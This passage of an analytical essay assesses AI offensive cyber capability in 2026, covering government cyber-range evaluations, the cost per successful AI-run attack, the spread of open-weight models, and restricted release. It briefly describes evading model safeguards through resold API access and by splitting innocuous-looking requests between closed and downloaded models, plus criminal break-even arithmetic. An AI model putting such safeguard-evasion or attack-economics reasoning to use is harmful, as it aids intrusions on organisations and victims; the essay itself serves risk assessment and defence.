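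AISI has also estimated how fast this skill is growing, using the length of task, in human expert time, that a model can complete with 80% reliability. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months, or growing nearly threefold a year. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, or nearly sixfold a year. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat both trends. It is unclear by how much, because the test had become too easy to measure Mythos Preview's ability. It had only six tasks that take an expert eight hours or more, and the model solved all six every time.

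The April and May ranges had serious limits, which AISI acknowledged. The networks had no active defenders or defensive software, and models were not penalized for setting off alarms. The models also started with network access, and the designers had built in a route for them to find. AISI concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack "small, weakly defended and vulnerable" systems.

The ranges had no equivalent of the suspicious employee and automatic alerts that stopped the 2019 attack on Coinbase. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, a report by Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) for the research organisation RAND, argues that testers now need active defenders who can detect and counter an attack, because models have become too capable for simpler settings. Such tests are harder and more expensive to build, and their results depend on how good the defenders are.

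*AgentCyberRange* (2026), a set of open cyber ranges published in June, gave sceptics some further support. It found that AI systems could complete a fair share of realistic attack tasks but were still "far from reliable end-to-end attackers". Results varied widely between runs, and the systems struggled with the long series of steps after a first break-in. They also left warning signs when defences were present.

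By August, however, The Last Ones was no longer a very demanding test. NIST, the US government's standards institute, reported that four publicly released closed models had finished it, the best of them in 7 of 10 attempts. Kimi K3, an open-weight model, had finished it in 1 of 10 attempts.

### The result of December 2026

AISI spent five months building a much harder range, Zero Energy, with the American security company SpecterOps. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review the design. The range simulates a company that does sensitive commercial research. Its network is divided into corporate, management and research sections and follows much of the usual security advice, including encrypted or signed internal traffic and software that monitors each computer for malicious activity. Most importantly, the designers did not deliberately include a way to break in. The model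 started with a connection to the network but no login, and its goal was to gain administrator control of the research section.

Two OpenAI models solved Zero Energy in every completed run, AISI announced on 1 December in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 12 out of 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in 11 out of 11, according to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, although it could nearly complete The Last Ones. Twelve straight successes don't prove that a model always succeeds, but a model with a success rate below about 78% would have less than a 1 in 20 chance of achieving them. The complaint from June about unreliable attackers no longer holds, at least in this setting.

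As well as running familiar hacking tools, the models formed hypotheses about the protected services, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools, according to AISI's technical report. The institute had not seen models work this way in its earlier ranges. Its chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that "we expected this range to hold for a lot longer". On the same day, the NCSC published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). The NCSC called the result "a significant step up in cyber capability", as KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) reports, and told organisations to reassess their risk.

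OpenAI has a formal version of the threshold that Martin describes loosely. It rates a model "Critical" for cybersecurity if, in Mathrubhumi's summary, the model can find and exploit unknown vulnerabilities across hardened systems without step-by-step human guidance. GPT-6 Astra became the first model with that rating on 3 September 2026, and AISI said the Zero Energy results support the rating. By this stricter standard, models crossed the threshold about three months after Martin wrote that they had.

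*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) lists many limits that the experiment still had. OpenAI's safeguards against hacking were off, so the results don't show what an ordinary customer could get the models to do. The systems lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards. A Windows feature that protects login secrets was also off for technical reasons, which could matter in an attack that depends on collecting those secrets. The network was small, with no cloud services or real users.

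The testers also misconfigured the range's router, which let the models disguise their connections as coming from inside the network and reach protected services without first breaking into the outer machines. This makes Zero Energy a less convincing test of a properly hardened network. The error offers companies little reassurance, though, because their own networks contain plenty of accidental errors, often alongside old equipment that the simulation left out. An ordinary office network that has grown for twenty years may well be easier to attack than the range. AISI added that more money, better supporting software or a human guide could have improved the models' results.

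Some evidence also comes from work outside simulations. Over two weeks, AISI staff used several frontier models to look for errors in a working copy of the institute's own cloud platform. They found and fixed several real problems, none of which had been planted for a model to find. Because the staff were testing their own system with permission, this doesn't show what an outsider could have done.

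The most important objection that later models have not overcome is the absence of defenders. Zero Energy had automatic protection on its computers, which the earlier ranges lacked, but no security staff or AI system to respond to an alarm. A typical successful run took GPT-6.2 Astra 15.4 hours, down from 42.6 hours for GPT-6 Astra, and the fastest took 5 hours and 18 minutes. These times fit Martin's forecast of attacks that take hours, provided that nobody interrupts them. An alert security team could notice an intruder and disconnect the machines within 15 hours, but an attack of that length could also run overnight, in about the time between the end of one working day and the start of the next.

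## What an attack run by AI costs

Martin's warning depends on attacks becoming cheap as well as fast, because skilled models threaten mainly a few rich targets if they are expensive to use. "Cheap" can refer to very different amounts. The price of a run is what an attacker pays for one attempt by a model. The price of a success also includes the failed attempts. The full cost of a profitable attack adds everything else a criminal has to buy or do, such as getting access to the victim and laundering the money.

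AI companies charge by the token, a piece of text usually a little shorter than a word. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) lists Mythos Preview at $25 per million tokens it reads and $125 per million it writes.

### From the price of a run to the price of a success

If a run costs c and succeeds with probability p, an attacker needs 1/p runs on average to succeed once. Therefore:

average price of a success = c ÷ p

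A $10 run that works one time in five costs $50 per success on average. This assumes that the attacker can keep trying and that one attempt doesn't affect the next. That is realistic for someone searching a copy of a program for flaws at home, but less so inside a company's network, where a failed attempt may raise an alarm.

Carlini and colleagues paid under $20,000 for about a thousand runs, or roughly $20 a run, in the search that found the 27-year-old OpenBSD crash bug. The run that found the bug cost under $50, but nobody knew beforehand which run that would be, so the cost of finding it includes all the other runs. With c at $20 and p at 1 in 1,000, a success costs $20,000.

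The search also produced "several dozen" lesser findings. If there were 36, each cost about $556, although an attacker might have no use for most of them.

One success in a thousand runs is also weak evidence of the true success rate, which could plausibly lie anywhere between about 1 in 40,000 and 1 in 180 (a 95% interval). At those rates, such a bug would cost between about $3,600 and $790,000. Even if the rate is exactly 1 in 1,000, another thousand runs would have a 37% chance of finding nothing as serious.

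AISI found that an attacker can also raise p by spending more on each run. Suppose doubling the token budget raises p from 20% to 30%. The average cost of a success then rises from 5c to about 6.7c, so several small runs are better value than one large run. On a hard task, though, a small run may have no chance of success, and the attacker has to pay for a large one.

### Prices from tests

Exploits for known flaws cost far more per run than the OpenBSD search, but the runs succeeded much more often. Carlini and colleagues priced two of the Linux exploits that Mythos Preview built. One cost under $1,000 and took half a day, and the other cost under $2,000 and took less than a day. More than half of the model's 40 attempts worked. If failed attempts cost as much as successful ones, including them would less than double the cost of each exploit, to under $2,000 and under $4,000. The researchers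 chose these two to show what the model could do, so a typical exploit may have cost less.

The success rate was a little lower on more recent fixes. In Anthropic's *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits*, Mythos Preview built working exploits for 8 of 18 Firefox fixes and 8 of 21 fixes to the core of Windows. At those rates, an attacker would pay for attempts on two or three fixes, on average, for each working exploit.

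*AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026), a study for Epoch AI, tested GLM 5.3, a much cheaper, open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. The model had up to 48 hours to attack each of six new Firefox releases, working from security fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet delivered to users. For all six releases, it built a web page that could read a file from a visitor's computer, at a cost of about $1,000 per release.

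The team spent more than $100,000 on Firefox, mostly on building a realistic test environment and on preliminary trials. That is about $17,000 for each of its six successes. A criminal who reused the method a hundred times would bring the average down to about $2,000, though the method might stop working first. Mozilla has already fixed a second flaw that the attacks on the latest versions relied on. The team also spent around $100,000 on Chrome without producing a working attack.

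A much lower price for Chrome has also circulated. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) describes a session in which a researcher gave a related model, GLM-5.3-Flash, the public information about a flaw that Google had fixed in Chrome, and the model built a working exploit. The session took 20 minutes of the researcher's attention and eight hours of the model's work, and would have cost $20.40 at Z.ai's prices, according to the blog post *Cybersecurity Is Proof of Work* (2026). This figure covers one successful session, so it has the same weakness as the $50 for OpenBSD. Ament and colleagues spent almost 5,000 times as much on Chrome and failed, perhaps because they left the model to find a usable fix by itself.

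The models with published prices for attacks on a whole network are different from those with published successes. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* prices a run of 100 million tokens on a simulated network at roughly $85 for Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 for GLM-5.2 and $1.19 for DeepSeek V4-Pro. None of these models finished The Last Ones, the simulated company network, so nobody can calculate their price per success.

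Mythos Preview did finish it, in 3 of 10 attempts in April and 6 of 10 in May, but AISI had published no price for those runs by October. The writer Drew Breunig estimated $12,500 an attempt by pricing all 100 million tokens at the rate of $125 per million. That estimate is far too high. The Opus runs cost only 85 cents per million tokens, even though Anthropic charges $5 per million tokens of new input to those models. Most of the tokens were presumably text that the model reread at every step, for which AI companies charge much less.

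*Cybersecurity Is Proof of Work* suggests a few hundred dollars a run instead, because Mythos Preview costs five times as much per token as Opus. At five times $85, or $425 a run, the price per success would be about $1,400 in April and $700 in May. Anthropic now sells the model's successors, Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1, for 60% less per token.

### Smart contracts

Smart contracts, the blockchain programs behind DeFi, allow a more direct test of whether an attack pays, because a researcher can run an exploit on a copy of the blockchain and count the money it would have stolen. Xiao, Killian and colleagues did this in October 2025 with 2,849 recent contracts that had no known flaws. OpenAI's GPT-5 examined each contract once and found two it could steal from. The runs cost $1.22 each and $3,476 in total, or $1,738 per success. The average theft would have brought in $1,847, for a profit of $109.

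Two finds are too few to show that such a search is reliably profitable. The larger theft was worth about $2,500, so if GPT-5 had missed the other one, the search would have lost nearly $1,000. But the search roughly broke even with a model that is now more than a year old. Xiao and colleagues also found that the tokens needed for a successful exploit had fallen by about 70% over four generations of Claude models. If the cost of the whole search fell by as much, each find would cost about $520.

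Most of the money went on contracts in which GPT-5 found nothing, so an attacker who can guess which contracts are vulnerable avoids most of the cost. *CyberChainBench* (2026) gives an idea of the cost when the attacker already has a vulnerable target. DeepSeek V4 cost $0.37 a case and scored 36.6% on exploits, Opus 4.7 cost $4.45 and scored 42.3%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro cost $14.92 and scored 20.2%. The score isn't exactly a success rate, but if it is treated as one, the costs per success are about $1, $11 and $74. Choosing a better model can therefore save more than choosing a smaller budget.

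*Re-Evaluating EVMBench* (2026) suggests that these prices shouldn't be treated as normal. Five AI agents had six hours each on 22 real incidents, and none of the 110 attempts produced a profitable exploit, so an attacker would have paid for them all and earned nothing. The best agent had scored 61.1% on an easier, hand-picked set of tasks. On the real incidents, agents often failed to understand how a contract depended on other contracts, or gave up after several failed transactions. Models have improved since that test in March, but the price of a successful attack depends as much on the target as on the model.

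### Compared with human work

GPT-5.5 solved one of AISI's reverse-engineering puzzles in under 11 minutes for $1.73. The puzzle involved working out how a program functions without its source code. An expert had needed about 12 hours, so the model's run cost about 14 cents for each hour of expert work it replaced.

The saving was smaller on the simulated network. In *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, the best run completed 22 of the 32 steps. The institute estimated at the time that an expert would need about 6 hours for that work and 14 hours for the whole attack. The run, by Opus 4.6, took around ten hours and cost about $80, according to the blog post *AI “Watershed Moment” or expensive pen tester?* (2026). It was slower than an expert but cost only about $13 for each hour of work an expert would have needed.

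AISI later raised its estimate for the whole attack to 20 hours. At an assumed fee of $100 an hour, an expert would charge $2,000 for it. Mythos Preview's $1,400 per success in April was not much less, but the $700 in May was about a third of the expert's fee. The saving is probably larger for exploits. Carlini and colleagues write that turning a public fix into an exploit used to take a skilled researcher days to weeks. Two weeks of work at the same hourly fee would cost $8,000, compared with $2,000 to $4,000 for Mythos Preview.

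Bug bounties, the rewards that companies pay outsiders for reporting or fixing flaws, are another measure of what human work costs. *BountyBench* (2025) tested AI agents on 40 of them. Counting each reward once, the agents found flaws worth $5,825 and wrote fixes worth $14,793.50. When told what type of flaw to look for, they found flaws worth $8,830, still less than their fixes were worth.

A bounty is an imperfect guide to what human work costs. The company pays only for successful reports, so hunters earn nothing for the hours they spend on unsuccessful searches. A criminal might also pay a different amount for the same flaw, based on how much he could steal with it.

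### Costs outside the AI bill

Somebody has to check what the model reports, and this can easily cost more than the search. noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026) cites a test in which people reviewed 759 crashes and confirmed only 9 zero-days. If a reviewer spends 15 minutes on each crash, each confirmed zero-day takes about 21 hours of review, or $2,100 at $100 an hour.

AISI had a similar experience when its staff looked for weaknesses in a copy of their own cloud platform. A model found a five-step route of attack for under £150 in tokens, and the whole project used less than £1,000. But the institute needed its most experienced engineers to separate the important reports from the rest. Thieves who attack smart contracts can check their results more easily, because they can run the exploit on a copy of the blockchain and see whether their balance goes up.

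Failed attempts also cost money, but researchers rarely publish the price. Mythos Preview scanned Linux several thousand times without producing an exploit that worked remotely. At $20 a run, the price for OpenBSD, 3,000 scans would cost $60,000.

Anthropic's study of N-day exploits lists further expenses that it didn't measure: finding computers that still have the flaw, delivering the exploit to them, and avoiding detection. Avoiding detection may change the prices most. AISI's early networks left it out, but if the victim notices a real attack, the attacker may lose both the access and the exploit, as Coinbase's attackers did in 2019. A careful attacker may need slower runs or a human guide, which raises c. An alert defender also lowers p.

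The criminal then has to turn the break-in into money. A launderer may take a share, and a victim may refuse to pay. *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits* (2025) points out that ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays, is attractive partly because criminals can already get tools for running the extortion. These tools keep the cost of collecting relatively low. A thief who stole something less familiar would have to do more work to profit from it.

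### Smaller victims

The same paper uses a simple model of when an exploit is worth building:

value = (profit per victim × number of victims) − cost of finding the flaw and building the exploit

This explains why criminals have mostly ignored software with few users. An exploit for a program with 10,000 users is probably cheaper to build than one for a program with 10 million, but nowhere near a thousand times cheaper. Suppose an attacker expects to make $1 per user. If a human expert charges $30,000 for the exploit, the attacker loses $20,000 on the small program. If a model can build it for $2,000, the attacker makes $8,000. The number of users needed to break even drops from 30,000 to 2,000.

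For an attack on a single company, the attacker needs to know the smallest payment that would cover the costs. Let c be the price of the expert or model for one attempt, h the other costs of that attempt, p the chance that it ends in a payment, and k the share of the payment that goes to launderers. The attack breaks even when the payment equals:

(c + h) ÷ (p × (1 − k))

The numbers below are illustrative. They are based on an h of $200, a k of 20%, and a human expert who works for 20 hours at $100 an hour.

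| Who carries out the attack | Price per attempt (c) | Chance of payment (p) | Break-even payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human expert | $2,000 | 10% | $27,500 |
| AI model | $100 | 10% | $3,750 |
| AI model, more often caught | $100 | 5% | $7,500 |
| Nearly free AI model | $1 | 10% | about $2,500 |

In this example, attacking a company that could pay $10,000 isn't worth a human expert's time, but it is worth doing with a model, even if defenders catch the model more often. Cutting the model's price from $100 to $1 matters much less, because the other costs hardly change. Once AI is cheap, a criminal gains more from better ways to choose victims or collect payments than from a cheaper model. Better defences also matter, because halving the attacker's chance of success doubles the payment he needs.

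Criminals won't necessarily attack every victim above the break-even line. A gang that has the staff to negotiate only ten ransoms a month will still prefer the ten victims who can pay most. Small companies would become routine targets if criminals also automated negotiation and collection, or if so many new criminals joined in that there were too few rich victims for all of them.

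## When ordinary attackers get the strongest tools

Low prices help criminals only if they can get a capable model. Martin expected that they soon could, as the price of the necessary hardware fell from $10 million to about $100,000 in "a year or two" and open-weight equivalents of Mythos appeared. Six months later, an open-weight model performs about as well as a version of Mythos on simulated networks. The hardware forecast is harder to check, but it matters less than it seems to because attackers can rent machines they can't afford to buy.

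### The rate the forecast implies

Martin forecasts a hundredfold fall in the cost of the hardware. The cost would halve about every eight weeks if that fall takes one year, or about every sixteen weeks if it takes two. By the end of November 2026, six months after Martin wrote, it should therefore have fallen to about $1 million on the faster schedule or $3.2 million on the slower one.

Better chips can supply only a small part of this. The computing power a dollar buys has historically doubled about every two years, which is a factor of 1.4 a year. The rest would have to come from models that do the same work with less computing or memory, which means a further factor of 7 a year on the slower schedule and 70 on the faster one.

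The price of a fixed level of hacking ability has fallen at roughly this speed. In July, AISI compared pairs of models of roughly equal skill, counting only tasks that both models solved every time. In one pair, Claude Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 a task, while GLM-5.2, an open-weight model released four months later, cost $6.12. If prices kept falling at that rate, they would drop about 15-fold in a year, which is within Martin's range.

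The other pair of models shows why that calculation is unreliable. Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 a task, and DeepSeek V4-Pro, released five months later, cost $0.28. The same arithmetic gives an absurd fall of about 9,000-fold a year. Prices include the seller's profit, and switching from an expensive company to a cheap one saves money only once. The comparison also covers only tasks that were easy for both models. On AISI's simulated company network, DeepSeek V4-Pro did clearly worse than Opus 4.5.

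Anthropic's price for Mythos-class models has fallen by 60% since April, a rate of roughly fourfold a year, which is slower than either of Martin's schedules. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) found in September that open models scoring just below the leading closed ones cost 30% to 60% as much. That saving would help an attacker, but it is much smaller than hundredfold.

Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a page that collects the group's research on the subject, includes an August 2025 estimate that models small enough for a consumer graphics card, which costs a few thousand dollars, match the frontier within a year or less. That goes further than anything Martin predicted. If the pattern holds, a home computer could have Mythos Preview's general ability by about April 2027. It is much less certain that it could match Mythos Preview at hacking, because a long attack tests a model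 in ways that short questions do not.

### The hardware for one copy

Kimi K3.1 Pro, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in October, is the best open-weight model to test the forecast on. Its download page, Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro*, lists 2.8 trillion parameters, the numbers that make up a model. Its predecessor, Kimi K3, has as many parameters and takes up 1.4 terabytes, according to Forkast. The download page labels the new model as 8-bit, which could mean it needs twice as much space. A laptop with 32 gigabytes of memory could hold about 2% of Kimi K3.

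Recent data-centre chips from Nvidia have 288 gigabytes of memory each. A server with eight of them could hold 1.4 terabytes and leave room for the text the model is working on, while 2.8 terabytes would need two servers. At an assumed $50,000 per chip, including its share of the server, the hardware for one copy costs $400,000 to $800,000, though prices vary a lot.

That is below even the $1 million on Martin's faster schedule, so his forecast looks too cautious, though he doesn't explain where his $10 million figure came from. It may be the price of the machines a company uses to serve many customers at once, whereas an attacker needs only one copy of the model. If one copy of Mythos Preview could already run on $1 million of hardware in May, the cost has fallen by at most a factor of 2.5.

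Smaller models suggest that the hardware cost could fall to $100,000. Amazon Ergo, an American open-weight model published on 1 December, has 1.1 trillion parameters. At the same precision, it would need about 40% of Kimi's memory, so the hardware would cost roughly $160,000 to $310,000. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) reports that Ergo's general ability matches that of Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June. Ergo's general ability score doesn't show how well it can hack.

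Kimi K3 is also a mixture-of-experts model (Maier, 2026, *Kimi K3.1 Pro*). It uses only some of its parameters for each token, so it needs less calculation than its size suggests, but it still has to store all of them. An attacker willing to accept slow answers could keep most of the model in ordinary computer memory, which is much cheaper. That might already cost less than $100,000. This setup would be poorly suited to the fast attacks Martin worries about, but slowness matters little to someone searching for flaws at home.

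### Renting and paying per use

An attacker who rented eight of these chips at an assumed $5 an hour each would pay $40 an hour, or $600 for a 15-hour attack. Buying the machine would be cheaper only if he ran it day and night for more than a year, even without counting electricity.

Paying by the token can cost even less, because the seller shares each machine among many customers. In AISI's tests, a successful attack by Kimi K3.1 Pro cost about $42 in usage fees (Faisal, 2026, *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests*).

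An attacker who spends $400,000 or more gains mostly privacy. A company that rents out bare machines sees less of what its customers do than one that sells access to a model, but it usually has their names and payment details. Nobody monitors a machine in the attacker's own building. Martin's forecast is therefore most relevant to states and large gangs, which have the money and a strong reason for secrecy. A smaller group would only have to wait for somebody to publish a capable model.

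### How far open-weight models trail

Researchers usually measure the gap in time. Raschka counts the days between a publicly available closed model first reaching a score and a company publishing the weights of a model that matches it. On a general index of ability, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November, compared with 95 days for Kimi K3 and 175 for Amazon Ergo. The gap also grows while an open-weight developer prepares its next model, so Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind by 3 December.

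Other estimates of the general gap are a little longer. In May, Epoch AI estimated four months on average, and in September, Mozilla estimated about 4.4 months. All of these estimates count from a closed model's public release, so the gap from a laboratory's best private model is longer.

*How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found that open models trail by 4 to 6 months on tests whose questions are public, but by 8 to 10 months on private ones. Developers can tune a model for a public test, deliberately or not, so much of the apparent catching up may come from that tuning. The private tests are probably the better guide to how a model would do on an unfamiliar network.

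On hacking, AISI estimated a gap of 4 to 7 months in July, down from 6 to 10 months for models released during most of 2025. Epoch AI's October estimate was 6 to 7 months, with GLM-5.3 as the best open-weight model. So the gap in hacking seems somewhat longer than the gap in general ability.

Kimi K3 was a clear example in July. AISI tested it with its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) at NIST. On ExploitBench, which has 41 browser flaws, CAISI (2026) reported a score of 32% for Kimi K3. The leading American models averaged 76%, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. Those models gained full control in an average of 20 of the 41 tasks, while Kimi K3 never did. On The Last Ones, the simulated company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, while the leading models reached step 28.5.

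Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports similar results. Kimi K3 kept track of a long attack much better than earlier open-weight models, but it had no verified success on FrontierCyber, Irregular's test on real software.

The Decoder suggests why a model that did well on general tests could have such a large gap. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, had accused Moonshot AI of distilling Anthropic's Fable, which means training one model on another's answers. Anthropic's safeguards block advanced hacking requests, so a model trained on Fable's answers would have few about hacking to learn from. If this is right, safeguards on closed models also slow down their imitators.

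The accusation may be true, but the explanation is less convincing now. Moonshot AI's next model, released three months later, was far better at writing exploits, and the company attributed much of the improvement to its own training.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the new model as Kimi K3 with substantially more post-training, which is further training of a finished model on particular kinds of work. Most of this was reinforcement learning, which rewards the model's successful attempts at tasks. According to Maier, Moonshot AI noticed that the model got steadily better at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities as this training increased.

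Moonshot AI traced the rise to security material in the general training data and some security tasks in the reinforcement learning. It left both out of the training for the version it meant to publish, but kept the ordinary coding tasks. It then compared the two versions on its own exploit test, which uses recently disclosed flaws in software such as Linux with the usual protections switched on. The model receives the source code and a short hint, and it passes if it can run code of its choice within three attempts.

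The version trained without the cuts solved 90.5% of the tasks, and the published version solved 81%. Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that Kimi K3 had solved 33.3%. The new training added about 57 percentage points, and the cuts removed about a sixth of that gain. A criminal with ten suitable flaws could expect to exploit eight of them instead of nine.

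The result suggests that hacking skill is hard to separate from programming skill. Someone who understands how a large program works and can test and correct ideas has much of what an exploit writer needs. Reducing a model's hacking ability much further might require making it worse at programming, which few companies would do voluntarily.

Anyone with the weights can also train the model further to restore some of the hacking material that Moonshot AI removed. Criminals may not need to, because AISI's testers used the model as released, without any tricks, and it refused none of their hacking tasks. The company hadn't added refusals strong enough to stop anyone.

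Moonshot AI defends the release by saying that Kimi K3.1 Pro remained behind closed models that had been public for at least three months. It didn't want a free model to advance the frontier of hacking ability. By the company's own figures, DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model, scored 85.7% on the same test. The cuts therefore moved Kimi K3.1 Pro from above its rival to just below it.

This is a reasonable rule for one company, and Moonshot AI deserves credit for publishing both figures, but it does very little to restrain a whole industry. If every developer may publish whatever a rival has nearly published already, the level can keep rising in small steps without any company breaking the rule.

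### Whether Kimi matches Mythos

An 81% score on Moonshot AI's test doesn't show that Kimi K3 equals Mythos. The company designed and ran the test, and it gave the model a hint that an attacker might not have. The test also seems easier than ExploitBench. Full success on both tests means the model runs its own code, which Kimi K3 did in a third of Moonshot AI's tasks but in none of ExploitBench's 41.

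The British testers provide better evidence. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), published on 8 December, compares Kimi K3.1 Pro with Mythos 5, Anthropic's June successor to Mythos Preview, on three new simulated networks. The first, Doing Life, is a small company network with antivirus software on every machine and other standard protections. Kimi K3.1 Pro completed the 23-step attack in 3 of 10 attempts and Mythos 5 in 2 of 10, according to Faisal. In a harder version, the models began outside the network with no login. Kimi K3.1 Pro succeeded once in ten attempts, while Mythos 5 got no further than step 21.

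With so few attempts, the models' results are only loosely "comparable". On the first network, Kimi's true success rate could be anywhere from about 7% to 65%, and Mythos 5's from about 3% to 56%. Either model could be several times as reliable as the other. But either would be useful to an attacker who wants one successful break-in from a few tries.

Both models failed every attempt on Zero Energy, the network that GPT-6 Astra had solved. None of the three networks had a security team to respond to alarms. AISI also didn't test how well Kimi K3.1 Pro builds exploits, the skill in which Mythos Preview had made its clearest advance. Ament and colleagues had already obtained working Firefox exploits from GLM 5.3, so open-weight models can build some exploits, but nobody has shown that they can do it as well as Mythos.

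Martin's prediction that open-weight equivalents "will follow" has therefore come true for attacks on modestly protected networks, just over five months after he made it. It remains likely but unproven for exploits.

### Access through other people's accounts

Attackers don't have to wait for open weights, because some of them use closed models under false pretences. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) reported in May that attackers were obtaining anonymous access to premium models on a large scale. Some went through middlemen who resell access, and others opened many accounts and exploited free trials. By November, Britain's NCSC was naming "illegal API resellers" alongside cheap open models as a reason why attacks cost less, as Alexander Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, reports. (An API is the connection through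 which other programs use a model.)

Resold access usually gives an attacker a stronger model than he could download, but the model's safeguards still apply. The developer may also notice a pattern across accounts and shut them down, although the reseller can open more. A careful criminal might use the resold model for work that looks innocent and a downloaded one for the rest. That would weaken safeguards that judge each request separately, since a request for a program to sort a list of computers isn't suspicious by itself.

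For the same reason, a ban on open-weight models would solve only part of the problem. A licence solves even less, because a thief is unlikely to obey it. *Kimi K3 weights are open (with an asterisk)* notes that Moonshot AI published Kimi K3 under restrictive terms.

### What restricted release bought

Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview on the assumption that similar models would soon spread. In April, it warned that "it will not be long before such capabilities proliferate" and said it wanted to put them to defensive use first. AISI similarly describes the gap between closed and open models as time for defenders to prepare.

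The case for doing this is that a few hundred well-chosen organisations can protect millions of others. When Apple, Microsoft or the Linux Foundation fixes a flaw, everyone who installs the update benefits, including companies without access to Mythos. Anthropic also gave $4 million to open-source security groups, whose volunteers maintain code that large companies depend on. Releasing the model to everyone in April would have given it to attackers and defenders on the same day, before anyone had used it to fix flaws.

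The head start lasted only about seven months, though, from Anthropic's announcement of Mythos Preview to the release of Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights. A large software company can search its main products and fix the worst flaws in that time, but it is a short time for a hospital that installs updates twice a year, or for the maker of a factory controller whose customers rarely install them.

Restricted access also left most defenders out. About 200 organisations had access, counting Anthropic's first partners and the two groups that followed. They could fix shared software, but they couldn't search another company's private code or correct its network settings. A regional bank had to do that itself, without the model. Anthropic widened access for qualified security professionals in three tiers on 6 October, only 29 days before the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro became public.

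Moonshot AI draws the opposite conclusion from the same problem. It argues that open models help defenders, such as teams checking old code that rarely gets a security review. There is some support for this. The Decoder reports that Hugging Face, a website that hosts open-weight models, used such models in July to help fend off an attack by OpenAI's models. But an open model reaches attackers and excluded defenders on the same day, and attackers can start using it sooner because they don't need a manager's approval.

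Restricted release was probably still worth doing, because it allowed seven months of fixes to widely used software, and defenders would otherwise have had no head start. Anthropic could have made better use of the time by admitting ordinary security teams sooner, though each new user would have increased the risk of a leak. It couldn't have made the head start much longer by itself, because that depended on how quickly its competitors caught up and whether they published their weights.

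The next head start may already be running out. AISI expects open-weight models to match today's best closed models during 2027. If the gap stays at four to seven months, an open-weight model as capable as September's GPT-6 Astra would arrive between January and April, less than a year after Martin's article.

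## Whether AI helps attackers or defenders more

If attackers and defenders soon have similar models, the advantage will go to the side that can do more with them. Martin thinks that is currently defenders, because they can give a model their own code, logs and history. He thinks they should win if they use such models first.

### The context advantage

Defenders usually know more about their own systems, but outsiders can now get some of that knowledge more easily than before. When a company releases a program such as a phone app, it normally keeps the readable source code secret and distributes only machine instructions. Carlini and colleagues report that Mythos Preview could work out how such closed software functions and build exploits for it. Keeping source code secret therefore protects a released program much less than it used to. Programs that run only on a company's own servers are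 safer because outsiders have no copy to study, and much of an exchange's most valuable code presumably runs this way.

Logs and history are even harder to reconstruct, but an attacker may steal or buy them. Coinbase support workers sold customer records in 2025. An intruder can also copy code and internal documents and give them to a model, which could read in an hour what takes a new employee months. The defender's advantage is largest before a break-in and shrinks quickly afterwards.

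There is limited evidence that context makes models better at finding flaws. In *BountyBench*, telling AI agents what type of flaw to look for raised the value of what they found by about half, but defenders normally don't have that hint. Martin's claim is plausible, since a model given information about how a system should behave can more easily detect when it behaves differently. How much a company's logs and history help is still unknown.

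A common objection is that an attacker needs only one flaw, while a defender has to close them all. Suppose a system has n flaws that would let an attacker in. The defender finds and fixes each one with probability d, and the attacker finds each one with probability a. If the two searches are independent, the chance that the attacker finds at least one open flaw is:

1 − (1 − a(1 − d))ⁿ

If a system has 50 flaws, and the defender fixes 90% of them while the attacker finds 20%, the attacker has a 64% chance of getting in. If the defender fixes 99%, that chance drops to about 10%.

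The objection is weaker than this suggests. Attackers often need several flaws in a row, as they did in 2019, so fixing any one of them can stop the attack. The attacker's and defender's searches also probably overlap, because similar models reading the same code tend to notice the same things. A defender who searches first can therefore remove the flaws that the attacker's model would be most likely to find. If the attacker can find only what the defender has already found, fixing those flaws leaves the attacker none to exploit.

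Martin's argument therefore depends most on defenders searching first, which helps only if they also fix what the model finds. He says very little about fixing it.

### From finding to fixing

The best public record of how many AI-found flaws get fixed is Anthropic's dashboard for open-source software. By 2 November 2026, Anthropic's models had found 37,966 candidate flaws (Anthropic, 2026). Outside security firms had checked 6,376 of them and confirmed 6,009. Anthropic had sent 5,087 reports to the projects' maintainers and knew of fixes for 629.

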